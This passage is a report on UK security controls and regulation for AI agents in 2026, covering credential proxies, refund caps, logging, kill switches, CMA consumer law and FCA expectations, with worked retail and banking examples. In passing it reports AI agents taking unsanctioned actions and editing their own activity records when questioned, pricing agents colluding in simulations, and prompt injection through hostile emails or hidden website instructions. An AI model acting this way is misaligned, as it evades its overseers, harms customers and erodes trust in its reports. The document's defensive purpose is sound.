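Everything an agent can log in to is part of its blast radius. Besides giving each agent its own identity, the NCSC recommends short-lived credentials and, where possible, a proxy that holds them. For a refund, the process might work like this:

1. The agent asks to refund £35 on order 4417. The request contains no key.
2. The proxy checks which agent sent the request and whether it may use the payment service.
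3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The payment service replies, and the proxy removes anything secret before passing the reply to the agent.

Because the proxy holds the key, a hostile email can't make the agent reveal it. Without the proxy, an attacker who obtained the key might use it from another computer for months, and switching off the agent would not stop them. But a hijacked agent can still request refunds through the proxy, so the limits on each refund matter as much as keeping the key secret.

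### The refund agent's blast radius

Suppose an attacker takes complete control of the refund agent. The payment software refuses any refund above £50 and allows no more than 200 an hour. Monitoring detects the attack and stops payments within 15 minutes of the first fraudulent refund. The greatest possible loss is

£50 × 200 per hour × ¼ hour = £2,500

The table removes one limit at a time and leaves the other two in place.

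| Limit removed | Example | Fraudulent refunds | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | £2,500 |
| £50 cap | The attacker chooses orders for £900 televisions | 50 | £45,000 |
| 200 an hour | Twenty copies of the agent each issue a refund every ten seconds | 1,800 | £90,000 |
| Detection in 15 minutes | The attack runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday | 12,400 | £620,000 |

With all three removed, the formula gives about £400 million, and the retailer would run out of money or orders first.

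The £2,500 figure depends on how the software counts refunds. If it allows 200 refunds in each clock hour, an attacker could issue all 200 in the first few minutes and take £10,000. An attack that began just before the hour could take £20,000, because the count would reset partway through. To keep the loss to £2,500, the software has to allow no more than 50 refunds in any 15-minute period.

The time limit is the least certain of the three because it depends on someone or something noticing the attack. AISI's staff ended their test within an hour of the alert, but the first unsanctioned action had happened up to three days earlier. The payment software enforces the cap and the hourly limit whether or not anyone is watching.

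The hourly limit is also looser than it needs to be. A retailer that pays 400 refunds a day averages about 17 an hour, so it could allow 60 an hour and reduce the maximum loss to £750. After a product recall, however, a tight limit would delay refunds to hundreds of genuine customers.

None of this measures harm to customers. If the agent can open 200 customer records an hour, it could expose 50 people's addresses in the same 15 minutes. The retailer needs a separate limit on how many records the agent can open, and a stricter limit on where it can send them.

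### Logs, attribution and the limits of monitoring

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to examine an agent's actions in near real time and afterwards. The logs should include the agent's transcripts along with access records and network traffic from the sandbox. The NCSC advises protecting logs and, where possible, making them immutable. AISI's agent altered its own public activity when someone questioned it, which is a good reason to keep logs where an agent can't edit them.

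Outsiders should be able to trace an agent's activity to its owner. The NCSC mentions doing this through internet addresses that anyone can look up and identifying details in outgoing messages. The refund agent's emails could state that an automated system sent them and give a number for reporting problems. This would tell fraudsters that they are dealing with an agent, but it would give a stranger who receives another customer's address a quick way to alert the retailer.

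Monitoring can still miss incidents. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts. The agent missed a set of tests that had internet access, and so missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The search's thoroughness depended partly on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

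The retailer has far fewer records to check, but a patient fraudster could avoid triggering any alarm. Two false £50 refunds an hour would be hard to notice among 17 genuine ones, and over 30 days they would cost £72,000. Alerts on unusual speed would miss this, but a weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods might catch it, because it checks for losses rather than odd behaviour by the agent.

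The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first, so that early problems are easier to notice, then extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

### Shutdown

When something goes wrong, the organisation should be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC says this may take more than stopping the agent's process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and its model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems run across many computers, so there may be no single plug to pull. Even a small company may use software that automatically restarts any program that stops.

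For the refund agent, an emergency shutdown could follow these steps:

1. The proxy stops adding keys to requests, so the agent can't issue refunds or send emails.
2. The network blocks all the agent's connections, including the one to the model.
3. The payment service cancels any refunds still waiting in the queue.
4. Staff save the logs and the agent's memory, then stop every copy of the agent.

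Cutting off the keys first ends the losses fastest, and saving the evidence before deleting anything helps the investigation.

A full shutdown isn't always necessary. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a soft pause, which suspends one transaction or queue while the rest of the system keeps working. The retailer could use one when a single customer's emails look suspicious. Rollback, which restores files or a database to an earlier state, can undo a false entry in the order records but can't recall an email or recover money that has left the account.

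TechTarget also describes circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when it passes a set limit. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. In the table's weekend example, an automatic stop on Friday evening could prevent most of the £620,000 loss.

Automatic shutdown can be a nuisance, and attackers could disrupt the retailer by sending enough suspicious emails to trip the circuit breaker every morning. The retailer therefore needs a fallback, such as a web form that sends claims to staff, and should practise switching to it. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. It covers only agents under test, but a live refund agent's shutdown procedure needs testing too.

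### What isolation costs

Isolation makes agents less useful and more expensive to run. AISI gave its agents internet access because it wanted realistic tests, and tightening the controls interrupted some of its work for about two months. A retailer that moved its refund agent to level 4 would have to buy or rent hardware, run a model on it and keep both up to date. It could also use only models that developers let customers run themselves.

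Allowlists need regular maintenance. If a courier moves its tracking service to a new web address, the agent can't check deliveries until someone updates the list. Staff dealing with angry customers may open the network temporarily and forget to close it again, which would put the agent back at level 1.

A deployer can use the blast radius to decide how much isolation to pay for. The cap and the hourly limit are easy to add to the payment software, and they reduce the possible financial loss to an amount that would not justify dedicated hardware. The customer database is a stronger reason to spend more. The retailer could start with fixed replies sent only to the address on the order, which would cost far less than running its own model.

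## Consumer law and the regulators' joint position, 2026

Sandboxes, payment caps and emergency shutdowns limit the damage a refund agent can do to the retailer's money and data, but they don't stop it from wrongly telling customers they have no right to a refund. Consumer law covers that failure, and it applies to ordinary shops outside the cyber security rules for essential services.

### The CMA's guidance for deployers

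The main guidance is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026 for businesses that use agents to answer queries, process refunds, recommend products or run marketing. It is not legally binding. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, calls it a useful starting point for understanding what the CMA will expect when it enforces the law.

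The CMA holds a business responsible for its agent's actions just as it does for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If the refund agent misleads a customer, the retailer can't defend itself by blaming the supplier. The CMA suggests that businesses use the guidance when talking to suppliers before they buy.

A business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. For example, a customer who thinks an experienced employee has examined their claim may be more likely to accept a refusal. The business should also not exaggerate what the AI can do.

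Before launch, the business should make sure the agent respects customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts, avoids misleading them by what it says or leaves out, and obtains any consent that consumer law requires. The CMA recommends testing the agent and using the results to improve it before customers use it. After launch, the business should check regularly that the agent complies with the law, and correct problems quickly.

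The CMA also tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop", but it uses the phrase loosely. In its refund example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. That person is "on the loop" in the NCSC's sense, because they don't approve each reply before it goes out. A retailer that audits a sample of conversations may therefore satisfy the CMA, but the audit would not count under data protection law as meaningful human involvement in each decision.

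### The CMA's powers

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, including misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive pressure. A misleading statement usually breaks the Act if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Giving up a refund claim counts as a decision, so a misleading statement by an AI agent can break the Act long after the sale.

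Until April 2025 the CMA had to take a business to court to enforce consumer law. It can now decide for itself whether a business has broken the law. It investigates, sends the business its provisional findings, considers the reply and issues a final decision, which the business can appeal to a court. It can order the business to compensate customers and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. Two law firms' notes, Ashurst's *Free agent?* and HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), stress that these powers apply whether a person or an AI agent misled the customer.

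For a retailer with a turnover of £1 billion, the maximum fine under consumer law is £100 million, compared with £40 million under the UK GDPR. The CMA would be unlikely to impose a fine anywhere near that size for a few wrong refusals that the retailer soon put right.

### A secure agent that misstates customers' rights

In its refund example, the CMA tells businesses to take account of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, and the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, which let people change their minds about most online purchases. The retailer's own terms may give customers further rights. An agent can easily confuse these rights, as the table shows for a kettle bought online.

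| What the agent tells the customer | The customer's position |
|---|---|
| "Your kettle failed after 45 days. Our returns period is 30 days, so we can't help." | The customer can no longer demand an immediate refund, but can still ask for a repair or replacement, and for money back if that fails |
| "You would need to prove that it was faulty when it arrived." | For a repair or replacement in the first six months, the law presumes that it was, unless the retailer shows otherwise |
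| "You opened the box, so you can't change your mind." | The customer normally has 14 days after delivery to cancel, and opening the box doesn't end that right |
| "You have 30 days to return unwanted goods." | If the retailer's terms promise 60 days, the customer has 60 |

A retailer can mislead its customers through an agent that has every control described so far, even if no attacker ever contacts it. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the filters find no hidden instructions in the customer's email because there are none, the payment cap has no payment to block, and the agent stays inside its sandbox. The alert for unusually high refunds is not triggered, because wrong refusals reduce the number of refunds.

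A deterministic control can make the problem worse. Software that rejects every return after 30 days probably keeps the retailer outside the rules on automated decisions. But if it makes no exception for faulty goods, it wrongly rejects every kettle that fails after day 30, while a language model might have decided some of those cases correctly.

The retailer can still use fixed rules if someone who knows consumer law writes them. The model would only classify each email as a fault report or a change of mind, and send the customer a question if the email is unclear. Software would then calculate the deadline from the delivery date and choose a reply that the retailer's lawyers have approved. Staff could test this with claims just inside and just outside each deadline, such as on days 14 and 15, or 30 and 31.

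### Finding and correcting mistakes

Complaints are a poor way to discover wrong refusals, because customers who believe the agent's answer have no reason to complain. The retailer needs to read conversations, and staff should choose carefully which ones.

Suppose the agent handles 2,800 claims a week and refuses 280, six of them wrongly. An employee who checks 50 of the refusals at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the employee picks 50 from all 2,800 claims, the chance falls to about 10%, because most of the sample will be refunds the agent paid.

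When a business finds a problem, the CMA expects it to act quickly, for example by refining the agent's prompts or workflows. Speed matters most if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A better prompt may not be enough to make the agent apply a legal deadline correctly, and the retailer can enforce the deadline more reliably in software. Correcting the agent also doesn't help customers it has already turned away, so the retailer should search its logs for similar refusals and contact those customers.

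The regulator may not need a complaint to discover a problem either. According to the DRCF, the CMA has built its own AI agents to find harmful practices such as drip pricing, in which a website adds unavoidable charges during checkout. A regulator could use similar software to ask a retailer's agent hundreds of questions about refunds.

Pricing agents also create a competition law risk that security controls would miss. In simulated markets, agents built on language models have kept prices artificially high without being told to cooperate. The DRCF advises businesses to consider this before using agents to set prices. Although the experiments did not involve real shops, the retailer would have reason to test a pricing agent against simulated competitors before letting it change prices.

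### From a call for views to a joint statement

The four members of the DRCF began gathering businesses' views on agents in autumn 2025. They made agentic AI the first topic of a new "Thematic Innovation Hub", and an official said at its launch that the DRCF wanted to learn "where regulatory clarity is most needed". IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reported that the DRCF planned to release detailed results in January 2026 and a broader report later that year.

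Firms told the DRCF that privacy requirements could take a long time to work through, and that small organisations, startups and sole traders particularly needed guidance. According to the law firm Wiggin, other findings were that businesses wanted the regulators' approaches to fit together and that agents were developing faster than anyone could check them. The DRCF suggested that developers could release new abilities in stages and monitor each one in use.

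The DRCF published the broader report, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March 2026. The report is expressly not policy, but it identifies two problems that existing consumer law may struggle with. The first is the bundling of actions, where a shopping agent might collect personal data, compare products, accept a seller's terms, pay and pass data to a courier without its user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. The second is "choice outsourcing", where people leave so much of the comparison to an agent that sellers compete to be selected by the agent instead of offering the best product or price.

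Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reminded businesses that they already had the CMA's March guidance to follow. The DRCF's next step was to seek more feedback from industry and develop a coordinated framework, according to MLex's *Closer coordination on agentic AI adoption, risks sought by UK digital regulators* (2026).

By the autumn, the regulators had turned to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer, for example by shopping, switching supplier or paying. On 30 October they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators would work together as more people used them. Unlike the March paper, it set out the regulators' position, but it did not change the law.

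### The letter to ministers and the launch of Muse

On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state for business and for digital matters, and the minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) said the letter updated ministers on its work and set out what the regulators expected of firms launching personal agents. In a passage quoted by Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*, the regulators complained that, although some firms had approached them early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

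Early contact matters because an agent is much easier to change before launch. Once thousands of people have connected their email and bank accounts, a supplier that narrows the agent's access may break tasks they rely on.

Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, thought the government had been slower than the regulators. No senior figure appeared to have published a position on how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens. Loosemore argued that rules designed for shopping would not be enough, because public services are universal and mistakes in them can have much more serious consequences. If an agent gives the wrong income on a benefit claim, for instance, the claimant can't switch to another provider.

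Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said it had spent several weeks discussing the launch with Meta, which had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not describe the changes or declare the product compliant. It said it would watch how Muse worked in practice and act if it had concerns.

The statement also set out what is expected of other suppliers. They must explain an agent's risks and limitations when people sign up, and again when people need that information to make a choice. Users must be able to easily control what the agent can access and how much it does without asking. The terms must match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A supplier would probably not meet this requirement if it advertised an agent that "takes care of your bills" while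 its terms made users responsible for checking every payment.

These expectations also apply to a retailer that gives customers its own shopping agent. In the March guidance, the CMA said that a business running an agent that finds deals, for example, should make clear how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and what links the business has with suppliers.

The CMA and the ICO recommended that consumers start with an agent's most limited mode and check its permissions regularly. They also opened a form for people to report their experiences. The reports may give the regulators evidence of problems that a supplier's own tests missed, though people can report only the mistakes they notice.

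### When the customer also has an agent

A retailer can receive messages from personal AI agents even if it doesn't use one itself. If an agent asks for a refund, the retailer needs to know whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate, so a retailer that banned agents completely would shut out many genuine customers. In 97.7% of those legitimate sessions, the agent gave no verified information about its own identity or its user's, which suggests that a retailer can't simply admit agents that identify themselves and turn the rest away. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem and used its own classification.

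A safer approach is to let customers link an agent to their account. The customer signs in on the retailer's website and chooses what the agent may do. The retailer then issues the agent a credential that covers only those actions and that the customer can cancel. The retailer can require more evidence as the possible harm increases:

| What the customer's agent asks for | What the retailer could require |
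|---|---|
| The returns policy | Nothing, because the information is public |
| The delivery date of an order | A linked account |
| A refund to the original card | A linked account and the usual refund checks |
| A refund to a new card | Confirmation from the customer |
| A voucher instead of a refund the customer is legally owed | Confirmation from the customer, who would be giving up a right |

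Consent is harder to establish than identity. A customer may have told the agent to "sort out the kettle" without expecting it to send the retailer a photograph of their kitchen or accept a voucher. Bundling makes this worse, since the agent may finish the whole task before the customer checks on it again. The retailer could reduce the risk by sending important information, such as the price and cancellation rights, to the customer's own email address as well as to the agent. Contract law determines whether the customer is bound by what the agent agreed.

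The agent's messages are also untrusted text. An attacker might have planted instructions in something the agent read earlier, and the agent could pass them on to the retailer's refund agent. Conversely, if the retailer hid an instruction on its website telling visiting agents to accept vouchers, it would be carrying out a prompt injection against its own customers.

It is less clear how consumer law would treat subtler persuasion. The test under the 2024 Act is usually how a practice affects the average consumer's decisions. A product description written to appeal to language models might influence an agent without misleading any person who read it. The customer could still get a worse product, but the CMA would have to show how the description affected a decision by the customer, who may never have seen it.

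Personal agents can also disrupt a retailer's security controls. A rule that suspends automatic refunds after two flagged emails from one sender works as intended only if each sender is one person. If a personal agent service sends claims for 5,000 customers from a single address, two suspicious messages could suspend automatic refunds for all of them. The retailer would need to count flagged messages by customer account. It should also keep a simple way for people to claim in person, because the CMA warns businesses not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights.

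### Ofcom's part

Ofcom regulates agents only where they fall within its existing responsibilities. A retailer's agent is most likely to do so under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services that let users share content with one another and services that search more than one website or database.

An assistant that searches only the retailer's own catalogue is unlikely to count as a search service. The DRCF warns that the assistant might be, or include, a regulated search engine if the retailer lets it search other shops' websites to compare prices or find something that is out of stock, though this depends on the facts. If it is, the retailer would have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraudulent listings, and content harmful to children. A developer could therefore bring the retailer under these duties by adding one search tool, which is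 a good reason to involve a lawyer when an agent's tools change.

Ofcom, which regulates telecoms companies, is considering how agents may change customers' experience of buying and using telecoms services, and whether its rules need to change as a result.

### How much guidance to issue

Businesses disagree about how much more the regulators should say. UK Finance, the trade association for banks and other financial firms, named areas where it found the rules unclear but warned against premature guidance. Other respondents wanted more certainty.

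UK Finance's position is less contradictory than it sounds, because a firm can want an answer and still fear getting one too early. Detailed guidance can tie everyone to assumptions that soon become out of date. In March, the DRCF described most agents as needing close supervision and handling only a few steps. Less than eight months later, Meta was offering the British public an agent that could act on its own. Guidance on approval screens written for the agents the DRCF described might have suited Meta's agent poorly.

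Waiting also causes problems, because firms still have to decide what to build. Cautious ones may avoid useful products while less careful ones go ahead. Large companies can pay for legal advice on four overlapping regimes, but a sole trader who buys a refund agent for £50 a month can't. Different guidance from each regulator would not help much either, which is why businesses asked for a consistent approach.

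Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA does not favour sweeping new rules for now, because they could be "heavy-handed". Its March guidance is short and relies on principles and examples. This works well for questions with settled answers, such as whether a retailer is responsible for its agent, and firms have nothing to gain by waiting for more guidance on them. It helps less with how to verify a customer's agent, but technical standards for that are still developing, and a detailed rule could favour a method that few agents end up using.

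Meta's experience supports both sides to some extent. The March guidance had been available for months, but Meta changed its terms only after talking to the CMA. More detailed guidance might have prevented the problem, or finding it might have required direct discussion. The CMA offers to talk to any business planning to launch a personal agent, but it could not spend several weeks with every small retailer that installs a refund agent, so those retailers depend much more on what the regulators publish.

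## What financial regulators expect of firms using agents, 2026

Small retailers rely heavily on published guidance, but banks and insurers also have supervisors who can ask them directly about an agent. Like retailers, they must obey consumer and data protection law, and they must also follow financial rules that predate AI agents, because the FCA has chosen not to write a separate AI rulebook. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a firm has to work out how existing rules on customers, accountability, suppliers and resilience apply to each use of AI.

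Suppose a bank wants an agent to find money that customers don't need in their current accounts and move it into savings accounts that pay more interest. Nobody at the bank would review each transfer. The table shows how the main rules would apply to this agent.

| Rules | Firms covered | What they mean for the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) | Nearly all firms authorised under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, but not payment or e-money firms | A named senior manager answers for the agent |
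| Consumer Duty | FCA-regulated firms whose work affects retail customers | The bank must avoid foreseeable harm and check how customers fare |
| Operational resilience | Banks, building societies, insurers, payment and e-money firms, and the largest investment firms | Customers must still be able to use their money if the agent or its model fails |
| Outsourcing | All regulated firms to some degree, with stricter rules for banks and insurers | The bank stays responsible for work it gives to the agent's supplier |
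| Critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | A designated supplier owes duties directly to the financial regulators |
| SS1/23, on model risk | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate capital with their own models | People who did not build the agent's models must test them |

All of these are binding except SS1/23, a supervisory statement that sets out what the PRA expects. A bank that departs from it has not automatically broken a rule, but its supervisor can demand an explanation and improvements.

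### How the rules work

Under the SM&CR, the regulators approve a firm's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The firm must check that less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. An agent can't hold either kind of role.

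The Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, help customers pursue their financial objectives, and monitor the results for customers. A firm could fall short of the duty if its savings agent earns most customers a few pounds a month but regularly leaves others unable to pay their rent.

The operational resilience rules concern services whose failure could seriously harm customers or the financial system. For each service, a firm must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can accept, including a time limit. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible conditions. Suppose the bank allows 24 hours to restore customers' access to their everyday money. If the agent moves money at 6 p.m. on Friday and the savings system then fails until 10 a.m. on Sunday, customers have waited 40 hours.

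A bank that outsources an important function needs access to information about it, the right to audit the supplier and a plan for leaving, but may have little power to negotiate these with a large AI company. The critical third parties regime, in force since January 2025, partly addresses this by letting regulators investigate designated suppliers and set rules for them. A bank that uses a designated supplier keeps all its own duties.

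SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It expects a bank to keep a list of its models, rank them by risk, govern their development and use, have independent staff validate them, and limit the harm they could do. These expectations suit a model that predicts loan defaults, because validators can compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. An agent is harder to validate because it may take different steps each time. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that SS1/23 predates the widespread use of generative AI and does not explicitly address all of the technology's risks.

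### From the Treasury Committee to the Mills Review

British banks were piloting agents in late 2025. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected the first consumer products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She said the FCA would apply the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to them.

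In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that this approach was not enough. It found that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing the public to "potentially serious harm" (Maddock-Jones, *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*). Firms had "little practical clarity" about how to apply the rules. The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for.

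The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected part of the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, denying that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the Bank was already running simulations, including of herding, where many AI systems make the same trades at once. The FCA agreed to publish examples of good and poor practice but did not propose new rules.

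The FCA had also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) was published on 6 July and drew on 140 written submissions. It describes a spectrum of autonomy with five roles for the human. The right-hand column applies them to the savings agent.

| Human's role | What the AI does | Savings agent |
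|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Adds up last month's bills when the customer asks |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works out a savings plan with the customer |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Suggests an account, which the customer opens |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Prepares a £400 transfer and waits for the customer to accept |
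| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Moves money daily and reports each month |

An approver is a human in the loop, and an observer is a human on the loop. Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous. But accountability becomes harder to trace as the human's role shifts towards observer, especially if models change over time or the firm depends on outside suppliers.

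The review makes seven recommendations to the FCA:

- Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't.
- Strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system.
- Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI.
- Put in place the foundations for finance carried out by agents.
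- Build AI tools that help the FCA's supervisors find problems across many firms.
- Develop a trusted public-interest service that uses AI to help people manage money.

These recommendations place no duties on firms. The FCA plans to review the perimeter within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, and the senior managers regime and Consumer Duty will stay as they are.

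Mills's consumer research found that one in five UK adults were open to AI making financial decisions for them. Interest was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few people realised that the usual routes to redress would not apply. These figures are a weak guide to how many people would use an agent, because those who are open to the idea in a survey may not give one access to their bank account.

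Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, so each extra percentage point of interest would earn savers £3 billion a year. Banks would have to pay much of that, which gives them a reason to design savings agents that move less money than they could.

### The October examples and survey

The FCA published its promised examples in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, drawing on its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a note by Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to examine firms' AI more closely, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

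The examples explain how existing rules apply and do not add new ones. On 30 November, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. The FCA revised the October page the next day, so a firm that saved a copy in October should check its work against the current version.

On 26 October the Bank and the FCA published the results of their fourth survey of AI in finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 105 completed the full survey, which contained the questions about agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

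| How much the agents can do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm could report more than one kind of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 2% is about two firms. Only 16% used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% expected to have agents making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

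The firms described their own systems, and the categories leave room for judgement. A bank might class the savings agent as acting within predefined rules because software limits each transfer, or as broadly autonomous because nobody reviews the transfers. The firms that answered may also differ from those that did not. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole industry.

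By contrast, a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The report was not specific to the UK, and it may have counted agents that act within fixed rules as autonomous. By that standard, many of the British firms' agents would also be autonomous.

In the British survey, 94% of responding firms had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial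 Times. Even with a thorough policy, a bank in that position could be slow to notice that a supplier's update had changed how its agent behaved.

### The November cyber guidance

In September the FCA published what firms told it about using the most advanced AI models in cyber security. AI was finding weaknesses faster than firms could fix them, according to A&O Shearman. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the firms also told the FCA that human oversight remained critical. The findings created no new expectations for firms.

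In November the FCA, the PRA and the Bank issued two further sets of material, one of which was a consultation on guidance to help firms prepare for cyber attacks and recover from them (Investment Week, *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise*, 2026). The proposed guidance advises boards to take responsibility for cyber security (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026).

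The other set out practices for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported that the practices were not binding and were separate from the consultation. The regulators warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

For example, the bank might learn on the 3rd of the month about a flaw in the software that connects its savings agent to customers' accounts. If it normally installs updates on the 28th, attackers have 25 days to exploit the flaw. The bank could disconnect the agent until it has installed the update, if customers can still move money themselves. Being able to switch off the agent without disrupting payments therefore makes it easier for the bank to meet the resilience rules.

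### The FCA's page on agents

The FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. The page addresses regulated firms, technology companies and social media platforms, and follows the four digital regulators' joint statement in October. In it, the FCA warns that agents can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

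Regulated firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their agents have, what risks the agents create, and what controls those risks require, in real time and under stress. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. For the savings agent, a real-time control might stop a transfer that would leave a customer overdrawn. A stress test might examine what happens if the agent's supplier goes offline on the busiest payday of the year.

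Companies that have never thought of themselves as financial firms may also need authorisation. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid authorisation by describing itself as a technology provider. Whether it needs authorisation seems to depend on what its agent does.

| What a technology company's agent does for a user | Likely position |
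|---|---|
| Explains how a type of savings account works | Probably needs no authorisation |
| Collects balances from accounts at several banks | Probably an account information service, which needs FCA permission |
| Pays a bill from the user's bank account | Probably a payment service, which needs FCA permission |
| Finds a loan and sends the application to a lender | Probably credit broking, which needs authorisation |
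| Recommends an investment on the basis of the user's circumstances | Probably financial advice, which needs authorisation |

Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it as they develop. For example, a software update that adds a button for paying bills could mean that a company needs authorisation. Personal context makes the need for authorisation harder to judge, because a chatbot that remembers a user's salary and debts may turn a general explanation of pensions into something close to a personal recommendation. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission. It also offers help through the AI Lab and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, for which it has not set a date.

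### Payments that a customer's agent requests

Banks also need to prepare for their customers' own agents. The FCA wants firms to consider how they would know they were dealing with an agent, what the customer had consented to and what the agent was allowed to do. Customers must also be able to get help if something goes wrong. According to Albu, firms should ask whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an AI agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

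The FCA has not told banks to accept or refuse payments made by AI agents. A bank that refused them all would struggle to enforce this if customers gave agents their passwords, because the agent's login would look like the customer's. A password also lets the agent do everything the customer can. A bank could instead let customers link an agent to their account with limits, such as payments of up to £100 to companies the customer has paid before. The customer would have to approve anything else in the bank's own app, where the agent could not give approval itself.

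The approval screen should take the amount and the recipient from the bank's own payment record, because a hijacked agent could describe a £900 transfer to a stranger as a gas bill.

### How a bank might run the savings agent

Suppose a customer has £6,000 in a current account that pays no interest. The agent predicts £2,100 of spending before the next payday and keeps another £500 in reserve, so it can move £3,400 into an easy-access savings account. At 4% interest, the customer would earn about £11 a month.

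The bank could make its head of retail banking responsible for the agent and record this in the manager's statement of responsibilities. The chief operations officer would manage the systems and the chief risk officer would oversee independent validation. If a new version of the model moved rent money out of thousands of accounts, the FCA could ask the head of retail banking who had approved the change, what tests they had seen and how quickly they could have stopped the transfers.

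**Limits.** Ordinary software should enforce the main ones, whatever the model outputs:

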